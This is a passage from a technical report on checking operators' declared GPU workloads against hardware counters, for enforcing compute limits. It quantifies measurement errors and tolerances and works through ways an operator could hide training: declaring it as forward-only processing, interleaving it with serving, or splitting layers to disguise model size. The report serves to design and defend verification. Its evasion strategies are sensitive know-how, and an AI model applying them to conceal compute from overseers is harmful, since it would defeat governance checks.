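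### Why an accurate trace can still miss

An honest operator's trace will never match the counters exactly. For tensor activity, the most important cause is that kernels multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks called tiles. If a matrix doesn't fill its last tile, the kernel fills the rest with zeros and multiplies those too, which keeps the tensor cores as busy as real data would. For example, a kernel with 256 × 160 output tiles computes 1,024 × 1,120 entries to produce a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, 15 percent more than the trace's dimensions give.

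Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead on thousands of matrix multiplications. For square matrices of arbitrary size with at least 4,096 rows, it averaged about 5 percent and reached about 12 percent. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, it could exceed 50 percent. The verifier can correct for the overhead by calculating FLOP from the padded dimensions if the trace includes each kernel's full name. In the main family of kernels that NVIDIA's matrix library uses on recent chips, the name includes the tile size, and Pedersen and colleagues predicted the hardware's count to within 1,000 FLOP in every case they tested. In two other families, the name doesn't give enough information, so the verifier would have to run the kernel and count the FLOP.

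Padding is worst in decode, where a small batch makes one side of the matrix very narrow. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured decode on an A100 with batches of 1 to 32 and found that the chip did up to 64 times as much matrix arithmetic as the model needed. A factor of 64 suggests that the kernel padded a batch of one to 64 rows. If kernels on an H100 did the same, tensor activity would be about 0.17 for any batch up to 64, instead of the 0.09 predicted above for a batch of 32. The trace would still fail against a reading of 0.5 unless the kernel padded the batch to about 185 rows or more, which the verifier should check before accusing anyone. The prediction can also be too high, because Karfakis and colleagues note that the library sometimes runs very narrow multiplications on the ordinary arithmetic units, where they don't register as tensor activity.

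Memory traffic is harder to predict than arithmetic, because reads from the cache, the fast memory on the chip (40 MB on an A100), don't add to DRAM activity. Kernels also reread their inputs as they move from tile to tile. Karfakis and colleagues compared several ways of predicting memory traffic with hardware counts from 99 training and inference runs on an A100:

| How the prediction treated tiles and the cache | Average error in memory bytes |
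|---|---|
| Each kernel moves its data once, with no tiles or cache | 15.2% |
| Kernels reread data for each tile, with no cache | 263% |
| Tiles and an unlimited cache | 43.5% |
| Tiles and a cache of the real size, empty at the start of each kernel | 10.6% |
| Tiles and a cache of the real size, with data kept from one kernel to the next | 5.3% |

The crude estimate in step 2 is therefore better than one that corrects only one of its two omissions, because the omissions partly cancel. The best method needs the order of the kernels and the sizes of all the data they share, which a detailed trace could provide. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) handles the cache more simply, with a factor that reduces the weight traffic according to model size. For a model hundreds of times larger than the cache, Panigrahy and colleagues' measurements suggest a factor close to one.

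Sparsity can halve tensor activity. Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros in matrices where at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. *peak flops*, a technical reference page, notes that the chip doesn't do twice as much arithmetic in this mode, although NVIDIA doubles the advertised rate. The 1,979 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA's product page lists for the H100 in 16-bit formats is the sparse rate. A verifier who used it for ordinary matrices would predict half the true reading. If the operator used sparse instructions but the trace lists only the dimensions, the prediction would be twice the true reading. The trace therefore has to state where the operator used sparsity.

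The number format also changes the peak rate. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the same number of FLOP produces half the tensor activity in 8-bit. A verifier can handle a mixture by dividing the FLOP in each format by the peak rate for that format, adding the results and dividing by the interval length. The trace needs to give the formats of both the arithmetic and the stored weights. If the weights in the decode example were stored in four bits each and the GPU expanded them to 16 bits before multiplying, memory traffic would drop to a quarter and the ceiling on tensor activity would rise from 0.09 to about 0.35. The matrix library can also complicate the prediction by running a calculation through the hardware for a different format from the one the programmer chose.

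Training software often estimates a job's FLOP from a formula for the whole model, and the formula can be wrong for a new design. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs for which the software reported 54 percent of the peak rate, while the counters showed 26 percent. The formula had assumed that part of the model worked on much larger matrices than it did. In another job, the software reported 26 percent and the counters showed 34 percent, because the formula omitted a forward pass that the job repeated to save memory. A kernel trace avoids both mistakes because it lists every repeated or smaller multiplication separately. An operator who declares only the model's size and the number of tokens might look dishonest because of a bug in the software.

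Timing errors matter most when intervals are short. If the trace and the counter log are 0.1 seconds apart, a one-second interval can include 0.1 seconds of the wrong activity, but the same error hardly affects a one-minute interval. Panigrahy and colleagues recorded the GPU's clock and the host computer's clock together every second and found that they matched to within about half a microsecond. Delays in the software that collects readings are a bigger problem, as the Aachen team found from its late log entries. A verifier can shift the whole trace by a fixed amount to find the best match, but shifting each interval separately would let a false trace match almost any readings.

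Long intervals also make hidden work harder for the verifier to detect. One 0.6-second training step hidden among the declared decode raises a one-second reading by about 0.25, which is easy to see, but it raises a 10-second reading by only 0.025 and a one-minute reading by 0.004. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports a 10-second interval on Perlmutter, a large American supercomputer. The effect of a single step there would be barely larger than the ordinary errors, although a training run consists of thousands of steps.

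### Calibration with known loads

A verifier can't learn from specifications exactly how a particular machine behaves, so it should run programs whose work is known exactly and compare the counter readings with the predictions. For tensor activity, these programs would be matrix multiplications of various sizes and formats, run at several clock speeds. If the readings plotted against the predictions form a straight line through zero, the verifier can use the slope to correct the conversion formula for that machine. For memory and NVLink, the programs would copy known amounts of data.

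*DELTA* (Zhang and Shcherbakov, 2020) applied this idea to AMD's GPUs. Its test program reads through a list in which each entry gives the position of the next, so Zhang and Shcherbakov could calculate in advance how often the data would be missing from the cache. A list that fits in the cache causes almost no misses after the first pass, while a list at least twice the size of the cache, read in large enough jumps, causes a miss on every read. They stressed that errors can enter when the software selects the counters, collects the values or combines them into a final figure. A test with a known answer checks all three steps together.

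Panigrahy and colleagues used the same approach to predict counter readings for copies, writes and reads of 2 to 4 GB. Their predictions were accurate to within 0.28 percent on one computer and 0.005 percent on another. The first computer was also running a desktop, whose screen updates read memory. The team measured the idle machine's traffic beforehand and subtracted it, but some error remained because the desktop's traffic came in bursts. The correction also couldn't fix a discrepancy in writes to one type of memory allocation, which produced 15 percent more traffic in the counters than expected, for reasons the team didn't establish. A verifier should therefore calibrate with the same kinds of memory that the declared programs use.

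Results from one machine may not transfer to another. In *Large difference between dcgmproftester and specs*, another forum thread, a user ran NVIDIA's load test on an A100 rented in Google's cloud and got only 155 to 160 TFLOP/s, compared with about 253 in NVIDIA's example. A reply suggested that virtualization might be the cause, or that the test is a poor benchmark. The user didn't report the tensor activity reading, so the counter may have shown the shortfall correctly. In *How to measure Tensor FLOPs?*, a user with a consumer GPU calculated that a program was running at about 85 percent of the peak rate, while a tensor counter in Nsight Compute showed 50 percent. An honest mistake about a chip's specifications could produce a gap like this, and running a known load would reveal it before the verifier checked any declaration.

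The operator benefits from a poor calibration, because larger apparent errors justify a larger tolerance. The verifier should therefore choose the test programs and repeat some of them later without notice. After the simple loads, the verifier should also run complete serving and training workloads, because errors from caches and padding depend on the mix of kernels.

### How tolerance limits undeclared work

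The wider the tolerance, the more work an operator could hide. If the verifier accepts any reading up to 0.02 above the prediction, an H100 at full clock speed can do 0.02 × 989, or about 20 TFLOP/s, of undeclared 16-bit matrix arithmetic without being flagged. That is small for one chip but large across a cluster. The table shows how long 10,000 H100s would need to reach the two thresholds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues if they used the whole tolerance continuously.

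| Tolerance in tensor activity | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 0.02 | 14 hours | 59 days |
| 0.01 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 0.001 | 12 days | 3.2 years |

The tolerance would have to be about 0.003 to keep undeclared work below 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. These FLOP totals are upper limits on the undeclared arithmetic. A real training run limited to 2 percent of each chip's time would waste much of that time, and it would also need memory for the model and its training data.

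Whether a tolerance of 0.003 is realistic depends on the workload. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests with simple matrix multiplications on an H100, predictions in a 16-bit format were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points before they corrected for padding, and 0.06 points afterwards. Across 608 real training jobs, the FLOP that the software reported differed from the counters by an average of 6.2 points. That average includes jobs the software miscounted, and the comparison did not use kernel traces, so a detailed trace should do better. Existing checks on AI models use much wider margins. For example, sept-usc's *Wave*, which tests claims about a language model's size against counter readings, measures its errors using claimed sizes 25 percent above and below the true one.

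A tight tolerance also produces false alarms. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with one reading per second generates 864 million comparisons a day. Even if an honest operator's readings exceeded the tolerance once in a million times, the verifier would have 864 alarms a day to investigate. Requiring a mismatch to last for several intervals would remove most of them, as long as the errors in neighbouring intervals are independent. Errors from padding or a misread number format aren't independent, because they last as long as the kernel runs.

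The verifier can partly avoid this trade-off by using a loose tolerance for each interval and a tight one for the total over a day or a month, because random errors shrink when averaged. If each one-second prediction had an independent error of 0.05, the error in the daily average would be about 0.0002. The limit on single intervals is still needed, because a daily limit of 0.02 alone would allow 29 minutes of training at full speed every day.

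Averaging doesn't reduce errors that always go in the same direction. If the calibration is off by 1 percent and the cluster's average tensor activity is 0.3, the error in that average will be 0.003, however long the verifier keeps measuring. On 10,000 H100s, that is almost enough to hide 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

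## Which false traces the counters rule out

When the readings fit a declared trace, the verifier has to ask how many false traces would have fitted equally well. The check depends on four premises:

1. Computing leaves physical totals on the chip, such as busy tensor-core cycles and bytes moved to and from memory.
2. A declared trace implies particular totals.
3. If the recorded totals differ from the implied ones by more than the tolerance, the trace is false.
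4. If they agree, the trace belongs to a set of workloads that would all have produced those totals, and the readings don't show which member of the set ran.

Every program leaves totals in the counters, but those totals are in busy cycles, not FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the A100's peak rates by number format. Its ordinary arithmetic units do 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while its tensor cores do 156 trillion in a reduced 32-bit format, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit. Training that avoided the tensor cores would run 16 times slower than 16-bit training and would raise the FP32 reading instead. On the tensor cores, one busy second could mean anywhere from 156 to 624 trillion operations, unless the verifier has separate readings for each format.

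A decode trace implies fairly specific memory totals. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the bytes read per generated token as the size of the weights divided by the batch size, plus the cached bytes for all earlier tokens in that conversation. In the paper, 177 profiles of real memory traffic supported the formula. For a 3-billion-parameter model in 16-bit, with batches of 32 and 1,500 tokens of context at 128 KB each, it gives about 385 MB per token. With batches of 16 it gives about 570 MB, so a trace with the wrong batch size implies a clearly different total. Niu and colleagues also point out that requests finish at different times, so the average number of answers in progress can be lower than the configured maximum. An honest operator whose trace recorded only the maximum would then fail the check.

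A mismatch between the counters and the verifier's prediction refutes the trace only if the prediction is sound. A verifier can base predictions on recordings of the declared work instead of formulas, as Kimpson did with supply current. When the recordings left out one kind of declared work, the check usually raised alarms on honest activity, which a verifier would notice. But if the recordings included hidden training, the check could miss later training. Kimpson suggests running known training now and then to confirm that the alarm still works, but found that this test doesn't expose every corrupted recording. A verifier using counters should also run this test.

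Kimpson and colleagues estimated how much hidden work a chip could do while its power record still matched the declared work. A chip's energy use is the energy per operation times the number of operations, plus overhead such as idle power. On an A100, they measured 0.79 picojoules per 8-bit operation on zeros and 19.5 picojoules per 32-bit operation on the numbers that used the most energy, so the same energy could support very different amounts of work. Even assuming that the verifier knew the declared work had run in 16-bit, they found that the power record couldn't rule out hidden 8-bit work equal to 1.16 times the most that the chip could have done in 16-bit. That figure assumes that several conditions favour the cheater at once, but they constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the 16-bit maximum. The limit fell to 0.059 under their tightest restrictions, which included letting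 the verifier rerun the declared work.

Tensor activity constrains the amount of work much more tightly. A tolerance of 0.02 leaves only 0.02 of the chip's capacity unexplained, provided the reading is genuine. The kind of work is much less certain, because many different lists of kernels can produce the same readings. DCGM offers about a dozen activity and traffic readings per interval, while one second of a trace can contain thousands of kernels, each with its own matrix dimensions.

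### Work missing from the trace

The check is strongest when the trace leaves work out. Suppose an operator trains a model for an hour at a tensor activity of 0.5 and deletes that hour's rows from the trace. The trace then predicts zero for 3,600 one-second readings that all show about 0.5. Padding, clock changes and timing errors can't explain a gap that large. Understating the work instead of deleting it hides little, because at the same activity and a tolerance of 0.02, the trace fails if it understates the arithmetic by more than 4 percent.

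The verifier should also investigate readings that fall below the prediction, since a trace can list kernels that never ran. Kimpson and colleagues had to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter can't confirm it. Tensor activity readings are a partial check on this assumption. The reading falls short if the declared work didn't run and nothing replaced it, but it matches the prediction if other work of the same size ran instead.

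### Training declared as forward-only processing

The 16,384-token training step on the 3-billion-parameter model takes about 295 trillion FLOP. A forward pass alone takes a third as many per token, so running 49,152 tokens through the model without training takes the same total. An operator could therefore train the model but declare that the GPU had only run forward passes on three times as much text, perhaps to classify documents or index them for search, and the declared work would imply the same tensor activity as the training.

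The match holds under a more careful count. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that attention increases the arithmetic by a fraction of about T/8D, where T is the sequence length and D is the number of values representing each token inside the model. With T = 2,048 and D = 2,560, a plausible width for a model of this size, the increase is 10 percent. It applies equally to training and forward-only work, so the factor of three stays the same.

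Other details do change the factor. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the usual 2:1 ratio of backward to forward FLOP can fall to 1:1 for a network's first layer and rise to 3:1 for some training with small batches. Repeating the forward pass to save memory raises the total from six to about eight FLOP per weight per token, equivalent to forward-only processing of 65,536 tokens. These variations don't help the verifier much, because the operator chooses how many tokens to declare.

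Combined memory traffic doesn't separate the accounts either. In each layer, the forward multiplication and the two backward ones use matrices of the same three sizes, b × d, d × e and b × e. Each multiplication reads two of them and writes the third, so by the simple estimate each moves 2(bd + de + be) bytes in 16-bit precision, and only the split between reads and writes differs. The table uses b = 16,384 and d = e = 2,560.

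| Work in one layer | Read | Written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward and two backward multiplications (training) | 362 MB | 181 MB | 543 MB |
| Three forward multiplications (three times the tokens) | 291 MB | 252 MB | 543 MB |

Unlike serving, training has to keep the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass needs them. By the textbook's rough count of 20 values per layer for each unit of width, a 28-layer version of the example model would store about 47 GB per step, far more than the cache can hold. In serving, software can discard an intermediate result as soon as the next kernel has used it. Karfakis and colleagues note that if a later kernel overwrites the discarded data while it is still in the cache, the data never reaches the GPU's main memory.

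How much this helps depends on the batch size in the trace. If the operator declares 24 passes of 2,048 tokens, most intermediate results could stay in the cache, but the GPU would read the weights 24 times, moving 144 GB. If it declares a single pass of 49,152 tokens, the intermediate results spill out of the cache and the total could approach 290 GB. The training step, including its optimizer update, moves up to about 178 GB, between these two figures. A verifier could rerun a sample of the declared batches and measure their traffic, which would be more reliable than these estimates.

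### Memory writes from the optimizer

Clear evidence of a weight update would expose the false declaration. *Gefen* (2026), a paper on reducing optimizers' memory use, describes Adam and its close relative AdamW as the standard optimizers. They keep two running averages for each weight, usually in 32-bit numbers. In an efficient update of the kind that *NOVAK* (2026) describes, the GPU reads four numbers per weight: the two averages, the weight, and its gradient, which is the backward pass's estimate of how the weight affects the error. It then writes back new averages and a new weight. With gradients and weights in 16-bit, it reads 12 bytes and writes 10, which comes to

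22 bytes × 3 billion weights = 66 GB.

An H100 needs about 25 milliseconds to move that much data at 80 percent of its memory bandwidth. This time varies widely with common software choices. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes training that keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit for accuracy, while *Gefen* describes an optimizer that stores the averages in 8-bit. Simpler software splits the update into several kernels that each reread and rewrite the same data. *NOVAK* counts about 20 memory accesses per weight for five such kernels, compared with seven for the efficient version.

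| How the software runs the update | Bytes per weight | Traffic for 3 billion weights | Time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit averages, 16-bit weights and gradients | 10 | 30 GB | 11 ms |
| 32-bit averages, 16-bit weights and gradients | 22 | 66 GB | 25 ms |
| The same, with an extra 32-bit copy of the weights | 28 | 84 GB | 31 ms |
| Everything in 32-bit, in five separate kernels | 80 | 240 GB | 90 ms |

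All four times are shorter than 100 milliseconds, the finest interval that DCGM and NVML's counter readings offer, so a reading can register the update but can't isolate it. The forward and backward passes in the example move about 112 GB in 0.6 seconds, which is a DRAM activity of about 0.06. In a 100-millisecond reading that contained the whole 25-millisecond update, DRAM activity would rise to about 0.24 and tensor activity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. At DCGM's default of one reading per second, every reading would contain one or two updates, and averaging would mostly hide the update's effect.

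Decode can produce a pulse similar to the update's, because it also loads the memory while the tensor cores are nearly idle. The update moves as much data as 11 passes through the model's 6 GB of weights, so a server that processed a batch of prompts and then generated 11 tokens for each would show much the same pattern in DRAM activity.

Separate counts of reads and writes would distinguish the optimizer from decode. The optimizer reads 36 GB and writes 30 GB, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Decode writes very little. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that reads 140 GB of weights to generate one token, while its activations and cached context account for less than 1.4 GB, so the ratio is at least 100 to 1 when the server handles one user at a time.

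The ratio of writes to reads is weaker evidence against a declaration of prefill, because prefill writes a cached record of every prompt token. At 128 KB per token, caching 49,152 tokens would write about 6.4 GB. If the GPU processed them all in one pass, it would read only about 6 GB of weights, so writes could rival reads without any training. Copying data also produces writes. Panigrahy and colleagues measured 8.8 GiB of traffic from a program that copied 4 GiB within GPU memory. The copy accounted for 4 GiB of reads and 4 GiB of writes, and clearing the program's buffers wrote another 0.5 GiB. A single burst of writes is therefore weak evidence of training, but 30 GB of writes every 0.6 seconds for days would be much harder to explain as prefill or copying.

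The weight update stands out less when each step processes more tokens. *GradPIM* (2021) found that weight updates made up 22.4 percent of memory accesses when training an image network in full precision, and 45.9 percent in mixed precision. In the example here the share is about 37 percent. With four times as many tokens per step, it would fall to about 14 percent, because the passes would move more data while the update stayed the same size. Developers who fine-tune a model often train only a small set of added weights. If those amounted to 1 percent of the model, the update would move 0.66 GB in a quarter of a millisecond.

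The weight update may not run on the GPU. *ZeRO-Offload* runs it on the server's CPU to save GPU memory. Gradients then leave the GPU over PCIe and new weights return the same way, at about 10 GB per second in each direction if both are in 16-bit. Text requests and answers use almost no bandwidth by comparison, so the verifier should check PCIe traffic as well as DRAM activity.

### Data exchanged between GPUs

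If eight GPUs trained copies of the example model and combined their gradients by ring all-reduce, each would show about 17.5 GB per second of NVLink traffic in each direction. NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot* states that each of N GPUs using this method sends and receives, in total, (4N − 4)/N times the size of the data they combine, or 3.5 times for eight GPUs. It also describes a newer method that reduces the multiple to 2, so the verifier needs to know which method the software used.

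NVIDIA developed that newer method for inference. When a service splits a large model across several GPUs, the GPUs have to combine their results in every layer. In another post, NVIDIA estimates that one query to Llama 3.1 70B, with 8,000 input tokens and 256 output tokens, requires each GPU to send up to 20 GB. The post also gives a throughput of 115 tokens per second per GPU for two H200s handling nine queries at a time. Together they would complete about 0.9 queries per second, so each GPU would send up to 18 GB per second, almost exactly the rate in the training example.

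NVLink traffic can contradict a particular trace, although it doesn't prove that training took place. A model with 3 billion weights fits easily on one GPU. If the operator declares that each GPU served its own copy, that workload doesn't explain 17.5 GB per second of NVLink traffic. To explain it, the operator would have to declare a model large enough to split across GPUs, which would change the predicted memory traffic and the amount of GPU memory in use.

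The direction of traffic can also rule out some false traces. Some services run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and send the cached context from one to the other, so prefill GPUs mostly send and decode GPUs mostly receive. The cached context from 49,152 prompt tokens would be about 6.4 GB every 0.6 seconds in one direction, whereas a ring all-reduce sends and receives equal amounts. DCGM reports the two directions separately, so a verifier could rule out a trace that attributed balanced traffic to cached context. This test doesn't rule out a trace that attributes the traffic to a split model, because split models also produce balanced traffic.

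Low NVLink traffic doesn't rule out training. A developer can fine-tune a small model on a single GPU without sending gradients to other GPUs. On H100s, NVLink normally connects the eight GPUs in one server. Traffic to other servers goes through network cards, so it would usually register as PCIe traffic. A large run could hardly keep both kinds of traffic low, because its GPUs have to keep their copies of the model consistent.

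### Occupancy and rhythm

Occupancy can help test the kernel names in a trace. Suppose a kernel normally keeps 48 warps resident on each SM of an A100, out of a maximum of 64. A verifier who ran it would expect an occupancy of 0.75. If the recorded occupancy were 0.25 throughout the hours when it supposedly ran, the name or the settings in the trace would be wrong.

Occupancy is poor evidence of training because it depends on the kernel's code, and forward and backward passes mostly call the same matrix-multiplication library. It is also averaged over all the kernels in the interval, so a verifier who finds a mismatch might not know which kernel caused it.

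Training has a regular rhythm because each step repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and update, usually on the same number of tokens, whereas the load on a service rises and falls with its customers. Rahman and Tajdari use this difference in their classifier. The first stage uses average power and utilization to identify work that loads the chip as heavily as training does. The second stage uses features such as periodicity to help distinguish workloads within that group. It drops the averages, partly because an adversary could imitate a particular level of use.

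The sampling interval limits how much of the rhythm a verifier can see. Readings every 100 milliseconds would preserve about 95 percent of the amplitude of the main 0.6-second cycle. Readings averaged over a second would preserve about a sixth of it and make the cycle appear to repeat every three seconds. Serving also has regular rhythms, but some are too fast for these readings to show. Solmaz reports Pope's description of servers that start a new batch about every 20 milliseconds. However, a service that processes stored documents in equal batches could have a cycle as slow and regular as training, so a trace that declares such batches would be consistent with the rhythm.

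Measuring over shorter intervals would make the rhythm more useful. Gargiulo and Kulp averaged supply current over half a millisecond, 200 times shorter than the shortest interval the counters allow. They found that a single optimizer update could still show up as a dip in current, even with inference before and after it. However, a GPU that briefly idled or slowed down could also trigger their test for a dip.

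### True totals and false labels

A trace can be accurate about every kernel and still misdescribe the job. For example, an operator could declare that it served the original version of a model when it served a fine-tuned version with the same dimensions. The GPU runs the same kernels on matrices of the same size, so the counter readings stay the same. Counters respond to the format and quantity of the numbers but hardly at all to their values. Power readings are slightly more informative. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation varied by a factor of 1.88 with the values being multiplied. An operator could also multiply matrices of zeros and declare it as useful work.

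Model size is easier to check. A verifier who knows the batch sizes and context lengths can use the formula from Niu and colleagues to calculate the size of the weights in bytes from memory traffic. Six gigabytes could be 3 billion weights in 16-bit, 6 billion in 8-bit or 12 billion in 4-bit. The tensor readings help narrow down the number of weights, because a model with more weights needs more arithmetic for each token. The counters still can't distinguish two models of the same size and design.

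The counters are even less useful for checking the purpose of the work. An operator could run the same forward passes to answer a customer's question, test a model before release or write examples for training another model. A better record of the inputs and outputs would help identify the job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounted for that traffic. The proposal explicitly does not address whether the declared work complies with the rules.

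### Permitted and forbidden work on one chip

Serving rarely keeps a GPU fully busy, so an operator could run training in the gaps. If the trace lists only the serving, the counters show excess activity and the trace fails, just as it would if the operator had deleted the training rows. If the trace also lists extra forward-only work to account for the excess, the verifier has to rely on the same evidence as before, but the signal is weaker. For a GPU that spends a tenth of its time on the example training job, average NVLink traffic falls from 17.5 to 1.75 GB per second, and the optimizer's share of memory traffic also shrinks.

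If the two jobs run in separate hardware instances, the verifier can compare each instance's readings with the trace for that instance. If they take turns on the whole chip, every reading that covers several turns combines both jobs. Kimpson and colleagues describe a related trade-off for power meters. More declared work makes hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less of the chip free for it, and none if declared work fully occupies the chip. In their A100 calculation, the most hidden work was possible when declared work used 42 percent of the chip's capacity.

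Spreading training thinly slows it down, but a large cluster can still do a lot of it within weeks. If 10,000 H100s each spent a tenth of their time training at half speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 23 days. To pass that off as forward-only work on a 3-billion-parameter model, the false trace would have to show about 167 trillion tokens processed. Niu and colleagues cite a figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month for all of Google's products in May 2026, so the operator would be claiming about a twentieth of that volume. If the declared model used 100 billion weights for each token, the number would fall to 5 trillion, but the verifier could still ask where the text came from and who received the results.

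### Work whose status depends on a definition

Some disputes would remain even if the verifier had a perfect record of every kernel. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, where GPUs that just generate sample answers run only forward passes. Whether their hours count as training depends on the wording of the agreement.

Pope estimates, as Solmaz reports it, that reinforcement learning takes between two and six FLOP per weight per token, because developers generate every sample but may not train on all of them. Pope also estimates that a developer minimizing its total costs would process roughly as many tokens in reinforcement learning as in the initial training on text. Both estimates are rules of thumb from a lecture, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, a definition that covered only the GPUs doing weight updates would leave out much of the computing that makes a new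 model.

Counters could sometimes help apply a broader definition. GPUs that generate samples need the latest weights, so they would receive a new 6 GB copy of the example model after every update or every few updates. An ordinary service changes its weights much less often. These transfers aren't conclusive evidence, because servers also reload cached context from main memory. At 128 KB per token, the cached context for about 23 prompts of 2,000 tokens would also total about 6 GB.

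Kimpson's recordings include fine-tuning runs that discarded every update, which put much the same load on the chip as training but produced no new model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the question of which computation should count towards a limit in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It adds that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

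### How tightly each claim is constrained

A declaration makes several claims at once, and a matching set of genuine readings supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Main evidence | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much matrix arithmetic ran | Tensor activity in each format | Work within the tolerance |
| When it ran | Tensor activity in each interval | Events shorter than about 100 ms, or one second at DCGM's default rate |
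| How many GPUs worked together | NVLink and PCIe traffic, and rhythms shared between GPUs | Whether they shared a training run or a model too big for one chip |
| How large the model was | DRAM and tensor activity, with declared batch sizes | Other models of similar size and design |
| Whether the weights changed | Memory reads and writes, counted separately | Small updates, and forward-only work in large batches |
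| Which model ran, for whom and why | None of the counters | Almost everything |

A shared rhythm is more informative when more GPUs share it. Eight GPUs working in step could be serving a large model, and newer systems connect groups of 72. According to Solmaz, providers of the largest models mostly serve each copy within one such group. If thousands of GPUs across many servers paused at the same moments every few seconds, serving would be a poor explanation.

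Because the counters limit how much work the GPUs could have done, a verifier sometimes doesn't need to know its purpose and can treat all matrix arithmetic as possible training. An H100 with an average tensor activity of 0.3 does at most about 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year of 16-bit work. About 100 such GPUs couldn't exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, whatever their operator declared, unless they contributed to a larger run elsewhere. A cluster of 10,000 at the same activity could pass that total in less than four days.

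## Experiments on inferring GPU work from counters

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested false kernel traces against DCGM readings. In such an experiment, one team would run known work and write both accurate and false traces for it. Another team would compare the traces with the readings, and the experimenters would report how many false and how many accurate traces that team rejected. In the nearest equivalent, Kimpson checked a GPU's activity against a declaration of its work, but used a current probe outside the chip instead of counters.

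Other researchers have tested parts of the problem by checking claims about a model's size, comparing kernels with trusted runs, recognizing training without any declaration, and estimating how much arithmetic a job did. These tasks differ from checking a trace, so their accuracy figures don't carry over directly.

### Checking a claimed model size

The closest experiment is *Wave*, which checks claims about the size of the language model that a GPU is serving. A customer might want to know that a cloud provider is running a model as large as the one it charges for, or a regulator that a model stays under a size limit. The team, which publishes its code as sept-usc, presented *Wave* in March 2026 at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and operating systems.

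*Wave* takes each kernel's readings from Nsight Compute and searches for model dimensions that fit them but violate the provider's claimed limit. For example, if a provider claims to serve a model of at least a certain size, *Wave* looks for a smaller one that fits the readings, and finding one counts against the provider.

Counter readings limit the possible dimensions of a matrix multiplication, because its FLOP and bytes read depend on them. For example, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes four tokens in 16-bit arithmetic needs about 34 million FLOP and reads about 8.4 MB, nearly all of it weights. If the provider had claimed a layer with 25 percent more weights, the kernel should have read about 10.5 MB. The readings constrain the layer's shape less, because a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix has the same number of weights and would produce almost the same readings.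 In decode, bytes read are also more reliable than FLOP, because padding inflates the FLOP count.

sept-usc tested claims that were wrong by a known amount and claims that were true with room to spare:

| Type of claim | Claimed limit, relative to the true size | Correct result | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 0.75 | Accept | An honest provider faces an accusation |
| Minimum size | 1.25 | Reject | A provider gets away with a model that is too small |
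| Maximum size | 1.25 | Accept | An honest operator faces an accusation |
| Maximum size | 0.75 | Reject | An operator gets away with a model that is too big |

The minimum-size tests used models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families on two consumer cards, an RTX 4090 and an RTX 5080, and on an H100. Each run generated two tokens, one from prefill and one from decode, and the check used only the decode step.

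An operator who wants to pass off a large model as a small one could split its layers into several smaller multiplications, so that each kernel seems to belong to a smaller model. The maximum-size tests therefore included 14 runs of one configuration, of which one had no layers split, three had all of them split, and ten had between one and five layers split at random. Splitting hardly changes the totals. If the layer above became two kernels, each would read half of the weights, and only the 8 KB of input would be read twice. A verifier who adds up the counts for all the kernels in a step would get nearly the same answer, but has to know which kernels belong to the step.

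According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy from 24 counters per kernel. It adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so profiling an hour of declared serving would take 13 to 54 hours. Profiling one randomly chosen minute per GPU per day would take only 1 to 4 percent of the GPU's time.

A claim that was wrong by 10 percent would fall between the tested cases. DCGM's readings are also too coarse for *Wave*. The 3-billion-parameter decode example took at least 2.2 milliseconds per step, so even the shortest DCGM reading would average about 45 steps and every kernel in them. *Wave* is therefore better suited to a verifier who reruns part of the declared work than to one who monitors a live cluster. It also tests only how large a served model is, not whether the GPU spent other hours training.

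### Comparing kernels with trusted runs

A verifier could also compare a kernel's readings with those from a run known to be genuine. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) did this to detect attackers who interfere with other people's GPU programs, comparing later runs of each program with recordings made under safe conditions.

To detect attacks on a V100, they sampled four counts on every SM: instructions executed, memory reads, memory writes, and a rarely used memory operation. Before and after each real kernel, they ran a tiny kernel that performs the rare operation, to mark where the real kernel began and ended. A stretch of readings matched the recording if their correlation exceeded 0.8, and four mismatches in a row raised an alarm. For each program they collected 100 reference runs, 100 normal runs and 100 runs under attack.

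| Attack | GPU | Programs tested | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a kernel run the attacker's code | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipping kernels in a neural network | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Corrupting data through rapid memory access | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

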